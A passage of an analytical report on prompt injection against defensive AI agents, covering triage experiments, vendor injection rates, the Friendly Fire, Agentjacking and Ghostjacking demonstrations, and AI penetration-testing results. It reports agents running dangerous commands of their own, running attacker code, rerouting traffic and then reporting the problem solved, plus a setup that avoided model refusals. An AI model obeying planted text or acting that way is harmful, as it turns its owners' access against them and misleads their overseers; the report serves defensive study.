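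The planted text still affected what Sonnet did, even though Sonnet never ran the command the attacker asked for. It recognised the injection in 72% of trials, but in 19% it went on to run a dangerous command of its own devising. It ran no dangerous commands when the logs held ordinary errors without an attack.

Llama ran dangerous commands in 44% of trials even when the logs were ordinary. A company that let this model change its systems would risk damage without any attack.

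### An attacker who revises the text

All these attackers used texts written in advance. An adaptive attacker sees whether a text worked and revises it. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested an adaptive attacker against Gemini 4, one of the strongest models available in late 2026, and against the cheaper Gemini 3.1 flash-lite.

Canale simulated a company of 200 people with 35 sources of logs, modelled on what Google has published about its infrastructure. Conventional detection software raised alerts, and the model received each one with up to 25 of the events behind it, plus background from company records, such as a person's role, their usual hours and whether they were on call. It was instructed to treat every field as untrusted. If it classified an alert as benign with enough confidence, the system closed the alert without an analyst seeing it.

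The models made many mistakes before anyone tried to mislead them. In the main two-day run, the detection software caught 39 of 73 simulated attacks. Gemini 4 then closed every alert for 12 of those 39 attacks, and flash-lite did so for 17. But they also cut false alarms from about 33 a day to about 3.

Planted commands of the usual kind almost never worked. Even when they appeared in every field the attacker could write to, flash-lite closed only one case because of them, and Gemini 4 closed none. Gemini 4 judged some cases more harshly because of the commands.

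Canale then used flash-lite as the attacker. It wrote a text, received only the verdict, and tried again. The results below exclude attacks that the models had already dismissed without any planted text.

| Model reading the alerts | Attacks targeted | Closed after 1 try | After 4 tries | After 8 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 27 | 22% | 37% | 56% |
| Gemini 4 | 24 | 17% | 17% | Not tested |

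The texts that worked gave innocent-sounding explanations for the activity, and none told the model what to do. Separating instructions from data therefore doesn't help much here, as with the attacker's installation guide described earlier. Canale didn't test how often a human analyst would believe the same explanations.

Planted text roughly doubled Gemini 4's errors on these cases. The model dismissed four of 28 attacks without planted text and another four when the attacker added it. Flash-lite dismissed 19 of 46 without planted text and about 15 more within eight tries by the attacker. On these figures, manipulation is a serious problem, but ordinary bad judgement causes about as many errors. A company that tested an agent only for resistance to injection would overlook about half of the attacks the agent misses.

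The Gemini 4 result rests on only 24 cases, and four successes among them are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 37%. The attacker was also the weaker of the two models, and Canale's budget stopped it after four tries, so a better-funded attacker might succeed more often. However, a fixed policy on which alerts the defending model may close cut the attacker's success rate within four tries to 8%.

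Canale also measured the effect of access to company records. Without the background on people and machines, the share of all attacks still flagged after flash-lite's triage fell from 30% to 21%, and false alarms did not decrease. This is direct evidence that access helps the defender's agent. Canale tested the records and the adaptive attacker separately, so it's still unclear whether the records also help a model recognize a false explanation.

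### Injection rates for frontier models

AI developers run their own injection tests and publish the results in system cards, the documents that describe how they evaluated a model. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, as VentureBeat reported, shows that success rates varied widely by setting. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

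In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan, although its overall resistance to attack was close to Opus 4.8's. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed the model's system card, highlights that adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8.

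OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to find prompt injections. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, in August 2026 it succeeded about 0.05% of the time when it attacked GPT-5.6 Sol directly, as a user would. Instructions hidden in emails, web pages, files or tool output succeeded 3.77% of the time, about 75 times as often. The second rate is the relevant one for a company whose agent reads text written by attackers.

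For an independent comparison, Gray Swan ran a three-week public contest with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 entrants made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. An attack counted as a success only if it made the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user.

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
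| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, no extra safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, no extra safeguards | Up to 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Text hidden in material the agent reads | Average over OpenAI's tests | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (best of 13) | Public contest, 41 scenarios | Over 272,000 across all models | 0.5% | Gray Swan |
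| Gemini 2.5 Pro (worst of 13) | Public contest, 41 scenarios | Over 272,000 across all models | 8.5% | Gray Swan |
| Gemini 4 | Triage of simulated alerts, adaptive attacks | Up to 4 | 17% | Canale |

The table's figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are not for their best models, because both companies have released stronger ones since August. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out in September. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews a November card from Anthropic that again has a section on prompt injection in agents.

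Newer models seem to be narrowing the gap. The best evidence comes from comparing models within one test, such as the fivefold improvement from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5. Crude commands, which earlier research treated as a strong attack, now fail against even small models in the triage experiments. But progress is uneven and incomplete. Opus 4.6 did worse than the smaller Sonnet 4.6 in Shah's test, and every model in the Gray Swan contest fell to at least one attack.

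It's less clear that triage agents benefit as much as coding agents. Wang and colleagues found that most injection benchmarks use tasks that the user's request specifies completely, so a model can do well by ignoring anything in the data that might influence its plan. An analyst can't do that, because its verdict has to depend on the evidence. They also found that defenders mostly test against handwritten attacks, although 14 of the 37 attack papers they reviewed used automated methods to search for better ones. Gemini 4's 17% is a small-sample result from one simulation, but it comes from the right kind of task and is much higher than the rates for coding.

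### What a low rate means when attackers can retry

If an attacker makes n independent tries, each with probability p of success, they all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1% per try, 100 tries give 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or the 63% in the earlier example, and the attacker reaches a 50% chance after 69 tries. If a developer cuts the rate tenfold, to 0.1%, the attacker needs about 690 tries for the same chance, which isn't many for a program that sends web requests.

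Sonnet 4.6 never ran the attacker's command in 160 trials, but Shah's 95% confidence interval for the rate extends to 2.3%. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 90% of the time.

Real attempts aren't independent, mainly because targets differ, so the average success rate doesn't determine how many targets repeated attempts will succeed against. Suppose the average is 1%. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success against every target, 100 attempts per target will succeed at least once against about 63% of targets. If attempts always succeed against one target in a hundred and never against the rest, 100 attempts per target will succeed against 1% of targets, the same as a single attempt.

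The tests that count repeated tries fall somewhere between the two:

- Opus 4.6, operating a computer, gave way to 17.8% of first attempts. With independent tries the rate would have passed 98% by the 20th attempt, but it was only 78.6% by the 200th.
- Flash-lite's 22% on the first try implies about 86% after eight independent tries, and Canale observed 56%.
- Gemini 4's 17% implies a little over half after four, and Canale observed no increase at all.

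So applying the formula to a first-try rate overestimated the attacker's chances in all three cases. Sending the same text again may achieve nothing, since flash-lite gave identical verdicts when Canale ran 169 alerts through it twice. In the Emerging Evaluations Project's test, putting several copies of the poisoned entry among ten entries cut the attack's success rate from 60.4% to 13.6%.

However, an attacker who finds out what failed can write something better. In Gray Swan's contest, successful attacks kept arriving at a roughly constant rate. But contest entrants get feedback, while someone attacking a real company usually can't see whether its triage agent closed an alert and has to guess from what happens next.

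The attacker could practise on another model instead, but the results may not carry over. Canale took texts that flash-lite had written against the two Gemini models and tried them on a small model trained for triage. The texts raised the share of attacks it closed from 28% to between 36% and 40%. A second version of the small model, with further training, closed 15% of attacks without any planted text and between 13% and 21% with it.

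Failed tries can also give the attacker away. In Canale's test, more than 80% of the attempts led the model to call the case malicious. To see how much this matters, suppose each try succeeds with probability p, exposes the attacker with probability d, and otherwise changes nothing. An attacker who keeps trying until one or the other happens has a p/(p + d) chance of succeeding first. If p is 1% and d is 10%, that chance is about 9%, however many tries the attacker is willing to make. If d is only 0.1%, it is about 91%.

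The value of d depends mostly on where the attacker is. A public web server receives hostile requests all day, and a company rarely investigates each one, so an outsider who fails can try again from another address. The outsider can also put the planted text in a request they were going to send anyway. An intruder already inside the network on a stolen account risks much more with each try, because a single alert that reaches an analyst can make them lose the account and everything they have gained with it.

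## Demonstrations and incidents in which defensive tools were turned against their users

Security software was a target and a cause of failures long before anyone connected a language model to it. An antivirus program has to open every file that reaches a computer, including malicious ones, and it usually runs with very high privileges so that malware can't switch it off. In 2016 Tavis Ormandy of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, found that an attacker could exploit Symantec's scanner by emailing someone a file, because the scanner would open it even if the recipient didn't. On Windows some of the faulty code ran in the core of the operating system, so a successful attacker would have controlled the whole machine.

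SolarWinds sold Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. In 2020 investigators discovered that intruders, whom the US government identified as Russian intelligence, had hidden a back door in Orion's updates. About 18,000 customers received an affected update, and the intruders then broke into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. Orion was useful to them because customers had already given it passwords and a view of the whole network. The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 involved no attacker. The company's security software runs in the core of Windows so that it can monitor the whole system, and one faulty update crashed about 8.5 million computers.

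In each case the privileges that made the product useful also determined how much damage it could do. Organisations mostly kept buying antivirus and monitoring software, presumably because they expected it to prevent more harm than it caused. So privileged software that reads hostile input is an old problem, and it didn't by itself make defence futile.

Symantec's flaws were mistakes in particular pieces of code. Exploiting them took specialist skill, and the exploits stopped working once customers installed the fix. LLM agents have a different kind of weakness, prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in text that the agent reads. It has no comparable fix. The attacker can write the instructions in plain English, and the same text may work on products from different companies.

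AI agents also make more kinds of data dangerous. IANS Research's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) quotes a list that includes firewall logs, intrusion alerts, error trackers, mailboxes for reported phishing, fraud alerts and support tickets. Outsiders can get text into any of these. Conventional software mostly stores and displays that text, but an agent may act on it with the permissions its owner granted.

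### Friendly Fire

The clearest demonstration on a defensive task is Friendly Fire, which Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute published on 8 July 2026. They tested two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They added their own material to an ordinary open-source library and gave each agent a one-line request to perform security testing on it. The agent ran a program included with the library. If a real attacker had supplied that program, it could have done anything on the machine that the agent's permissions allowed.

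Milanov and Khlaaf used standard Linux installations of both agents, without plug-ins or special configuration files, but chose to run them in Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review. In these modes, a second AI system approves or refuses commands that would otherwise wait for a person. Users had to switch these modes on at the time, as The Hacker News pointed out, so "out of the box" describes the installation better than what most users were running.

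Milanov and Khlaaf wrote the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it also worked without changes on Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In Canale's triage experiment, by contrast, texts written against one model lost most of their effect on another. Transfer matters a great deal here because an attacker who plants something in a public library doesn't know which agent will read it.

In some runs, the newer models noticed that something was wrong but still ran the program. Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files didn't belong to the official version of the library, and Opus 4.8 noticed that the program didn't match its supposed source code. Similarly, in Shah's experiment with cloud logs, a model recognised most of the injections but still ran dangerous commands of its own. Milanov and Khlaaf also asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library contained any prompt injections, and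 both answered no.

Anthropic had designed auto mode with attacks like this in mind. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, lists running code copied from external repositories among the actions that the default rules block. One layer of the mode scans whatever the agent reads and adds a warning if the text looks like a prompt injection. A second layer, a classifier, judges each risky command using only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic hides everything else from the classifier so that planted text can't manipulate it.

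An injection therefore has to get past the scan and then get the agent to issue a command that looks safe and consistent with the user's request. A request for security testing probably makes this easier, because many commands could plausibly be part of one. The classifier also treats the repository the user is working in as trusted by default, which suits developers working on their own code better than people checking someone else's.

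Both companies had disclosed that their modes could fail. Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of those real cases, it identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reported that OpenAI's reviewer refused 99.3% of synthetic injection cases. The paper also warned that the reviewer "should not be treated as a guarantee of security", since testers had already misled it into approving commands.

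It's hard to say how serious Friendly Fire is in practice, because AI Now published no success rate. Milanov and Khlaaf say only that they repeated the attack "numerous times, with success". They stopped once their program ran and didn't try to gain administrator rights, move to other machines or escape from a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach. The Hacker News knew of no criminal who had used the technique.

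They also did not compare using the agent with working without it. A developer who installs a poisoned library and starts using it will often run the attacker's code anyway. The agent adds risk mainly when someone would otherwise have only read the code, or would have rejected the library after reading it. Milanov and Khlaaf describe one such case, in which a company has an agent check every update to its outside libraries before accepting it, and the check itself triggers the attack. In a real case of a poisoned update, attackers compromised the PyTorch Lightning library in April 2026 and used it to steal passwords and keys.

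### What the demonstration says about access

Milanov and Khlaaf conclude from the experiment that such attacks in general need only "the same access minimally needed" to use agents for defence. They reason that automated review is only worthwhile if the agent can work through a large task without asking permission for each command, and that an agent with this freedom can also run an attacker's program. They don't expect sandboxes or human approval to solve the problem, because programs can escape from sandboxes and tired people approve requests without checking them.

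In its accompanying policy brief, the AI Now Institute advises against using agents in cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure. It recommends that no agent read untrusted data if it can run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems, or if people use its output to make security decisions. The last condition is much stricter than the others because it would rule out every triage agent, even one that has no tools and only labels log entries. Labelling an alert is a security decision based partly on an attacker's words.

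Such strict advice makes more sense if defenders lose little by following it, and Milanov and Khlaaf call the offensive advantages of AI "alleged or yet-to-be-substantiated". The ransomware operation that Happe and colleagues describe makes that premise much less plausible, and a company that refuses to use agents still has to face attackers who use them.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* includes a reply from Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI. Mahammadli accepts most of the diagnosis, including that developers can't train the weakness away. But he blames a common way of building agents, in which a single process reads untrusted data, runs commands and has access to sensitive systems, with only a safety classifier to guard it. He thinks defenders can keep using AI, and that companies should separate these powers and control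 what the agent does as it runs.

Roey Eliyahu, the head of Salt Security, took the other side in ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against you*. He counted four published attacks of this type in two months and called the weakness "a structural property of how these agents work". Mahammadli could agree with that description, because it leaves open whether competent engineers could keep the flaw from doing much damage.

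So the dispute depends on whether reviewing outside code requires all of these powers together. Reading and assessing code doesn't. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, uses a language model to classify each proposed change to its code as benign or malicious, and sends the changes classified as malicious to its security staff. An attacker might cause the model to classify a malicious change as benign, but classifying a change doesn't require running it.

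Running the code helps an agent confirm a suspected flaw, but the agent can do this on a machine that holds nothing else. By default, Codex can read files, write to one chosen folder and run commands there without using the network. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within such limits. A reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. The actions came from general coding work rather than security review, and the 720 may include steps that the agent couldn't do without. Still, the snapshot suggests that most of the work needs less access than people give agents.

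Vaughan (2026) argues in *The Friendly Fire Exploit* that Codex's default settings would have stopped the attack. But according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer checks only requests to cross the sandbox's boundary, so a hostile program that stays inside would start without any review. Only the sandbox would then limit the damage. The Hacker News reports that in the set-up AI Now tested, the command ran directly on the host machine, without a sandbox.

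Friendly Fire therefore shows that a certain combination of powers is enough for an attack on current agents, but not that defenders need that combination.

### How the developers responded

Milanov and Khlaaf told both companies about Friendly Fire, although it fell outside either company's programme for reporting flaws. Neither company answered ITPro's request for comment before publication.

According to OECD's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's Claude Code Expose Developers to Remote Code Execution* (2026), researchers found in February 2026 that malicious configuration files in a repository could make Claude Code run an attacker's code and leak keys, and Anthropic patched these more conventional flaws. A configuration file has a defined effect, so the program's developer can change that effect or ask the user to confirm it. Friendly Fire didn't rely on configuration files, and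 AI Now argues that in its case the companies have nothing comparable to patch.

Both companies changed their approval systems over the following weeks. On 5 August, OpenAI released a version of Codex with what its change list calls "safer automatic-review defaults for cyber-capable models" (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI v0.146.1 Least-Privilege Runtime*). Vaughan connects the release to security disclosures in July, including a separate attack that researchers at the company Wiz found.

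Anthropic tightened auto mode and also gave it to far more people. On 14 August, five weeks after Friendly Fire, the mode that the attack depended on became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) doesn't mention Friendly Fire, but it reports several new tests. In one, the safety organisation Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The share that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic worked on the weaknesses that Apollo found.

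Anthropic also commissioned a comparison from a company called Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each.

| Agent and model | Attacks that succeeded with automatic review | Attacks that succeeded with no review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

Almost no attacks on Claude succeeded even without the review, so most of its resistance in this test came from the models. For Codex, the review stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

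The 0% is limited evidence of safety. The 720 attempts were repeats of 72 scenarios, and no successes in 72 scenarios is compatible with up to about 4% of similar scenarios working. If all 720 attempts had been independent, that limit would be about 0.4%. The testers had also developed the attacks against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, and didn't adapt them to the models in the comparison. Kinds of attack that weren't among the 72 scenarios could have a completely different success rate. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that later in August the security researcher Johann Rehberger misled auto mode with Opus 5 in three or four out of every five runs.

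Anthropic says auto mode doesn't eliminate risk and still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the comparison, so the Codex figures may also be out of date.

### Error reports and firewall logs

Other researchers have misled agents through companies' records of their own systems. In June 2026, Tenet Security, a startup that sells protection for AI agents, published a technique called Agentjacking. It uses Sentry, a service that collects reports of errors in a company's software. Many reports come from website visitors' browsers, so Sentry is built to accept them from anyone. Tenet submitted fake reports, and when developers asked their coding agents to fix the outstanding errors, the agents ran commands that Tenet had written.

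Tenet reported an 85% success rate across Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*. The agents obeyed even when instructed to ignore untrusted data. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* specifies that the 85% comes from controlled tests, and that other security products raised no alarm because the agent did only what it had permission to do.

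Tenet also ran tests outside its own laboratory. TechSpective (2026) reports that agents at more than 100 organisations, including a company worth about $250 billion, acted on a planted error. This comes closer than any other demonstration so far to showing what would happen in the field, because the companies had set up these agents for their own use. Tenet's larger figure of 2,388 exposed organisations is much weaker evidence. It counts organisations whose Sentry entry points Tenet could write to, which Sentry allows by design. Only those that also let an agent read the reports and run commands are at risk.

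Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June. Sentry acknowledged it but declined to fix the underlying cause, which it called "technically not defensible", and added a filter for one piece of text. Sentry has a point, since it can't know what its customers' agents will do with a report. But the companies that make the agents can't know which of a customer's data sources are open to the public, and the customer may not have thought about it.

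In August Tenet presented a related technique, Ghostjacking, which is closer to the triage work of a security team. When a firewall from the internet company Cloudflare blocks a hostile request, it records the request word for word. Tenet showed that an agent reviewing these records could mistake the attacker's text for a genuine finding and act on it. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* reports that the attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code in the set-up that Cloudflare recommends. The agent changed settings so that the victim's web and email traffic went to the attacker, then reported the problem as solved.

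The firewall worked correctly, and the attack reached Tenet's agent through the log of what the firewall had blocked. Pandey and Bhujang studied the same situation with artificial logs, but Tenet's agent could change the company's systems. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* covered the same presentation, and PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* notes that all the reported attacks were controlled laboratory tests.

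Infosecurity Magazine's article opens with the claim that half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, are vulnerable. It reports that 42% of them use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog, the other main product in the demonstration. But a company that uses Cloudflare isn't vulnerable to what Tenet showed if it has no agent reading its firewall logs, or if that agent can't change anything.

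Google's Gemini Cloud Assist, which helps customers run their cloud systems, had a milder version of the flaw in 2025. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) rated it medium severity. According to SecurityWeek, an outsider could send a company a request that left hostile text in its logs, and the text took effect when someone asked the assistant to explain the log entry. The attacker might then get the assistant to misuse connected services or show the user a convincing phishing link.

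Hackread's *Google Patches "Gemini Trifecta" Vulnerabilities in Gemini AI Suite* reports that Google rolled back the vulnerable models, stopped Cloud Assist from displaying malicious links and added several layers of protection against injection. Google could block the links without solving prompt injection because the assistant didn't need to show links to explain a log. Developers can block fewer harmful outcomes this way when an agent can run any command.

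In all these cases, someone planted text where an agent would read it. The cases differ in whether the user's request required the access that the attacker then used.

| Case | What the user asked for | What the attacker gained | Did the job call for that power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly Fire | A security check of an outside library | A program running on the user's machine | Running code, sometimes; running it on a machine with anything valuable, no |
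| Agentjacking | Fixes for reported errors | Commands running with the developer's privileges | Changing and testing code, yes; reaching the developer's other accounts, mostly no |
| Ghostjacking, with Cloudflare | A review of blocked requests | Control of web and email traffic | No, reading the log would have been enough |
| Gemini Cloud Assist | An explanation of a log entry | A phishing link or misuse of connected services | No |

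Ghostjacking did the most dramatic damage but is the weakest support for the claim that defenders' agents must have this access. The company could have let one agent read the firewall log and left changes to its traffic settings to someone else. Agentjacking is stronger support, because an agent that repairs software has to read error reports and be able to change the software. Running the agent on an isolated machine would protect the developer's passwords, but the attacker might still get a harmful change into the company's product unless somebody caught it in review.

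Tenet's researchers describe the common pattern much as Mahammadli does. They say the three products share one problem, which arises wherever a single AI reads outside data and can also act on it. In their demonstration with Sentry, though, splitting the work between two AIs didn't help, because the first could still pass the attacker's message to the second. Sentry's own assistant read the fake report and repeated the attacker's suggested fix as its own conclusion, and the coding agent trusted it.

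### Text that real attackers have written for AI readers

Researchers produced all the cases above. People outside research have also planted text for AI tools to read, though the public examples are less impressive.

In June 2025 the security company Check Point described a malware sample containing instructions for any AI analysing it to report that it had found no malware. Check Point tested the sample on two OpenAI models, and the instructions didn't work on either. The malware looked unfinished, and its author may only have been experimenting. In December 2025 Koi Security found a package on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, with a sentence telling AI scanners that the code was legitimate. The package also contained code for stealing passwords and keys, and people had downloaded it almost 19,000 times. The downloads aren't evidence that the sentence fooled a scanner, since most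 people who install packages don't scan them with a language model.

In 2026, the maintainer of jqwik, a tool for testing Java programs, was fed up with AI-assisted programmers and added an undisclosed instruction for coding agents to delete their users' jqwik tests and code. Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but some other agents didn't, according to AI Now. The instruction was in real use and could do damage, but it targeted programmers rather than defenders.

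The two malicious files tried to change a scanner's verdict, and neither tried to take over the scanner. Changing a verdict is easier to attempt, because a criminal who is going to publish the package anyway only has to add a sentence, which may help even against a scanner that can only read the file. Both sentences were crude, of a kind that hardly ever worked in the triage experiments. The researchers' attacks were far more carefully made, so a defender can't conclude much about skilled attackers from these two failures.

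None of the reports discussed here describes a criminal taking control of a company's security agent. Such takeovers may be rare, perhaps because attackers still have easier ways in or because few companies had given these agents much power by 2026. They may also happen without companies noticing. After an attack like Ghostjacking, the records would show the company's agent using its own account to make a permitted change, and the agent would report that all was well.

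The demonstrations can't fill this gap, because researchers publish the attacks that work, and Tenet sells a product that protects against them. They do show that outsiders can turn widely used agents against their owners under realistic conditions. Estimating how often this will happen also requires knowing how many companies run agents with the necessary combination of powers, how often attackers try, and how many attempts get past the companies' other defenses.

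## What AI penetration tests and observed attacks show about attackers' needs

Needing access puts defenders at a disadvantage only if attackers' agents can succeed with much less of it. Researchers have tested such agents on real and simulated networks, and in 2026 some agents also broke into organisations that hadn't agreed to a test. The results depend a lot on how much access the agent starts with. Some tests give it more than an outsider has, such as a password or a foothold (a way to reach machines inside the network).

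### How public knowledge replaces inside information

*On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe and Cito, 2025) traces how quickly the research developed. In 2021, a review by Mirsky and colleagues concluded that AI wasn't mature enough to carry out attacks without human supervision. Two years later, an LLM agent could gain extra privileges on a single Linux machine that researchers had deliberately made vulnerable. By early 2025, agents were attacking whole test networks, including one built on Active Directory, the Microsoft system that most large companies use to manage accounts and permissions. Running the prototype that attacked the Active Directory network cost between $0.10 and $11.64, depending on the model.

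Happe and colleagues report that one existing research tool improved by a factor of 16 to 25 when it ran on newer models, from around November 2025.

Happe and Cito think LLMs suit penetration testing because much of it is pattern-matching, such as connecting a version number or an error message with a known flaw. Over 90% of the world's 1,000 largest companies use Active Directory, so a mistake that a tester has seen in one network often turns up in the next. Models have also learned from the many incident reports and hacking tutorials on the public internet. Happe and Cito base part of this explanation on one author's 13 years as a professional tester, because few people have studied how testers work.

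If they are right, an attacker's agent can partly make up for its lack of inside information. The details of a company's network are confidential, but much of the network resembles other companies' networks.

LLMs sometimes invent facts, but Happe and Cito argue that this matters less in penetration testing than in other software work. Human testers also guess, and a few invented facts are like extra guesses. If an agent invents a password, the login page rejects it and the agent tries something else. A triage agent gets no such correction if it invents a reason why an alert is harmless and closes the alert.

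This is a real advantage for attackers, but it comes from the feedback each job provides, and it would remain if the triage agent had no privileged access. More access might reduce it, since company records made the triage model more accurate in Canale's simulation. The advantage is also smaller in a monitored network. A failed attack can lock an account or crash a server, and Happe and Cito warn that running an agent repeatedly may expose a covert test.

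### Ten professionals and ARTEMIS

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) is the most realistic comparison with human testers. The researchers paid ten professionals to look for flaws in a university's computer science networks of about 8,000 machines, and had AI agents do the same job. Part of the networks was open to the internet, and the rest could be reached only through the university's private gateway. The university scans its machines for flaws every month and sets deadlines for fixing them.

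The researchers built their own agent system, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model divides the work among other agents. A separate stage checks each finding before ARTEMIS submits it. They ran two versions and scored the first ten hours of each.

The version whose supervisor drew on several companies' models came second overall, behind one of the humans. It submitted 11 findings, nine of them valid, and cost $59 an hour. The other version used only GPT-5, cost $18 an hour and came seventh, with six valid findings out of 11. The paper's abstract mentions both the second-place finish and the $18 hourly cost, which belong to different versions.

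Lin and colleagues put a professional tester's pay at about $60 an hour. At these rates, a valid finding cost about $66 from the better version of ARTEMIS, $30 from the cheaper one and $87 from the average human over ten hours. These figures exclude the cost of the people who set up the agents and watched them throughout, and they count trivial and critical flaws equally.

Every participant had an account with a student's permissions. That is more access than a stranger has but far less than a security team has, and an intruder could get it by stealing one student's password. The ten humans got in through weaknesses such as outdated servers and weak or default passwords, and each found at least one flaw that gave them full control of a machine.

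ARTEMIS missed some flaws that humans found, so the researchers tried the GPT-5 version again on four of these, with hints of varying detail. It found at least three of the four with the most detailed hints, but at most one when told only which machine to examine. Lin and colleagues conclude that ARTEMIS had the technical skill for these attacks but often didn't recognise where to use it. The sample is tiny, with only one attempt at each level of detail, but the results suggest that inside information would help an agent a great deal. A defender who knows the system can supply this kind of hint.

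Attackers also need a model that won't refuse to help. Claude Code and another existing tool refused to do the penetration test, but ARTEMIS got no refusals from the same models. In 2025, at least, how an agent was set up could be enough to get around the model developers' restrictions.

The test provides little evidence about whether an agent can avoid being caught, because the university's IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. The researchers also watched for anything in the network that might hijack the agents, and saw no agent misbehave for that reason.

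### Simulated company networks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges to test advanced models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that ends with control of a whole company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed half the steps on average.

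AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished three of ten. The same version of Mythos also completed three of ten attempts on Cooling Tower, which *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

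In both ranges, the agent starts with access to the network. AISI placed flaws for it to find, and nobody defends the machines. Agents face no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them.

The attacks are cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a full-length run at about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and modify. On the test range The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model from seven months earlier. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that the best closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, were nearly completing the range by then.

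AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which it expected to remain difficult for some time. The range simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with many standard defensive practices in place and no deliberately planted way in. AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) that both models had solved it in every run they completed.

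Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its predecessor succeeded in all 11 completed runs but typically took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had nearly completed the earlier range, failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, but even that would be very high for a network without a planted flaw.

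Under the rule that an attack is worthwhile when p × V is greater than C, an attack that costs $168 and nearly always works would pay off against almost any company. But Zero Energy was easier to attack than a real network in several ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the range had automated security controls but no team watching for intruders. It also had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the agents fewer ways in but also less to explore.

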